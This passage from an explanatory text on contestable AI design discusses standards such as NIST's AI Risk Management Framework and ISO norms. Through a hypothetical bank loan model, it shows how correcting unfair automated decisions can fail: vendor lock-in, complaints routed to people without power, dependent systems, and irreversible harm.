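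Several published standards describe parts of the cycle. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and use this feedback when evaluating the system. It also recommends plans for monitoring, overriding and retiring a system. Following these recommendations would help with the stages that Lu and colleagues found neglected.

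ISO 9241-210, an international standard for designing interactive systems around their users, describes the cycle. Designers study how and where people will use a system, specify what those people need, produce a design and evaluate it against those needs. They then repeat whichever steps the evaluation shows are necessary. The standard is not specific to AI, and it focuses more on users than on people like the refused applicant, who never uses the loan model.

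ISO/IEC TS 6254, which covers explainability in AI, sets out what different groups may want from explanations and describes methods that could provide it at different points in a system's life. It could have given the practitioners at Daimler Truck a common vocabulary. None of these documents sets a pass mark for a particular system, so the bank still has to choose and defend figures such as 8 of 10 or 5 points.

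### Where the cycle breaks

A corrected model can go wrong again. Suppose the bank starts recording each applicant's employer nine months after the release and retrains the model. Many residents of the district work for the same few new firms, and their average loss rises from 3 points to 11. The model still ignores the postcode and the branch, so checking the old correction would not reveal the problem. The monthly test detects the larger loss, but only because the panel wrote the requirement about residents' scores and not about the postcode.

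A bank that bought its model may be unable to correct it. Lu and colleagues note that vendors often assemble their products from commercial and open-source components, so even the vendor may depend on somebody else. The bank could add 40 points to residents' scores after the model produces them. This works if everyone in the district loses 40 points, but in the two-feature model only residents with high debts do, so those with low debts would gain 40 points they had never lost. A better protection is a contract that lets the bank test the model, report a bad rule and obtain a correction by a fixed date. The bank has to negotiate these terms before it buys the model.

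Objections can also reach people who have no power to act on them. TU Delft's *Designing the sparks for a conversation* describes a prototype charging station for electric cars, designed by Alfrink, on which users can look up a record of the charging speed and file a complaint if they think it is unfair. Users can therefore see the decision and object to it, but if their complaints go to a help desk that cannot change how the station works, it will keep allocating power by the same rule. The loan panel avoids this because it can order a change, although a bank's directors could still ignore its orders or appoint only members who agree with them.

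Other systems may also depend on the rule. Perhaps the bank's credit card department uses the same scores to set spending limits, and its finance department uses them to decide how much money to hold against losses. When residents' scores rise by 40 points, their card limits rise automatically, though nobody has tested whether that is wise. If the other departments object, the bank may put off the correction for months. It can reduce this risk by keeping a list of every system that uses the scores and running the old and new models side by side before the switch.

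Finally, the harm may already be done by the time a design cycle ends. During the pandemic, police in Rotterdam used camera cars to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart. According to TU Delft's *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*, the police were reprimanded in December 2022 for violating privacy law. The distancing rule had ended by then, so the reprimand could affect only future uses of the cars.

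The loan panel needed two years to establish that the district had recovered. It limited the damage by suspending the deduction first, which it could do because the bank could afford a few more defaults and could invite people to reapply. A hospital can't reverse the harm done by sending a patient home with pneumonia. Where mistakes are irreversible, people have to do more of the testing before release, begin with a small group, and let the system make only suggestions until they know how it behaves.
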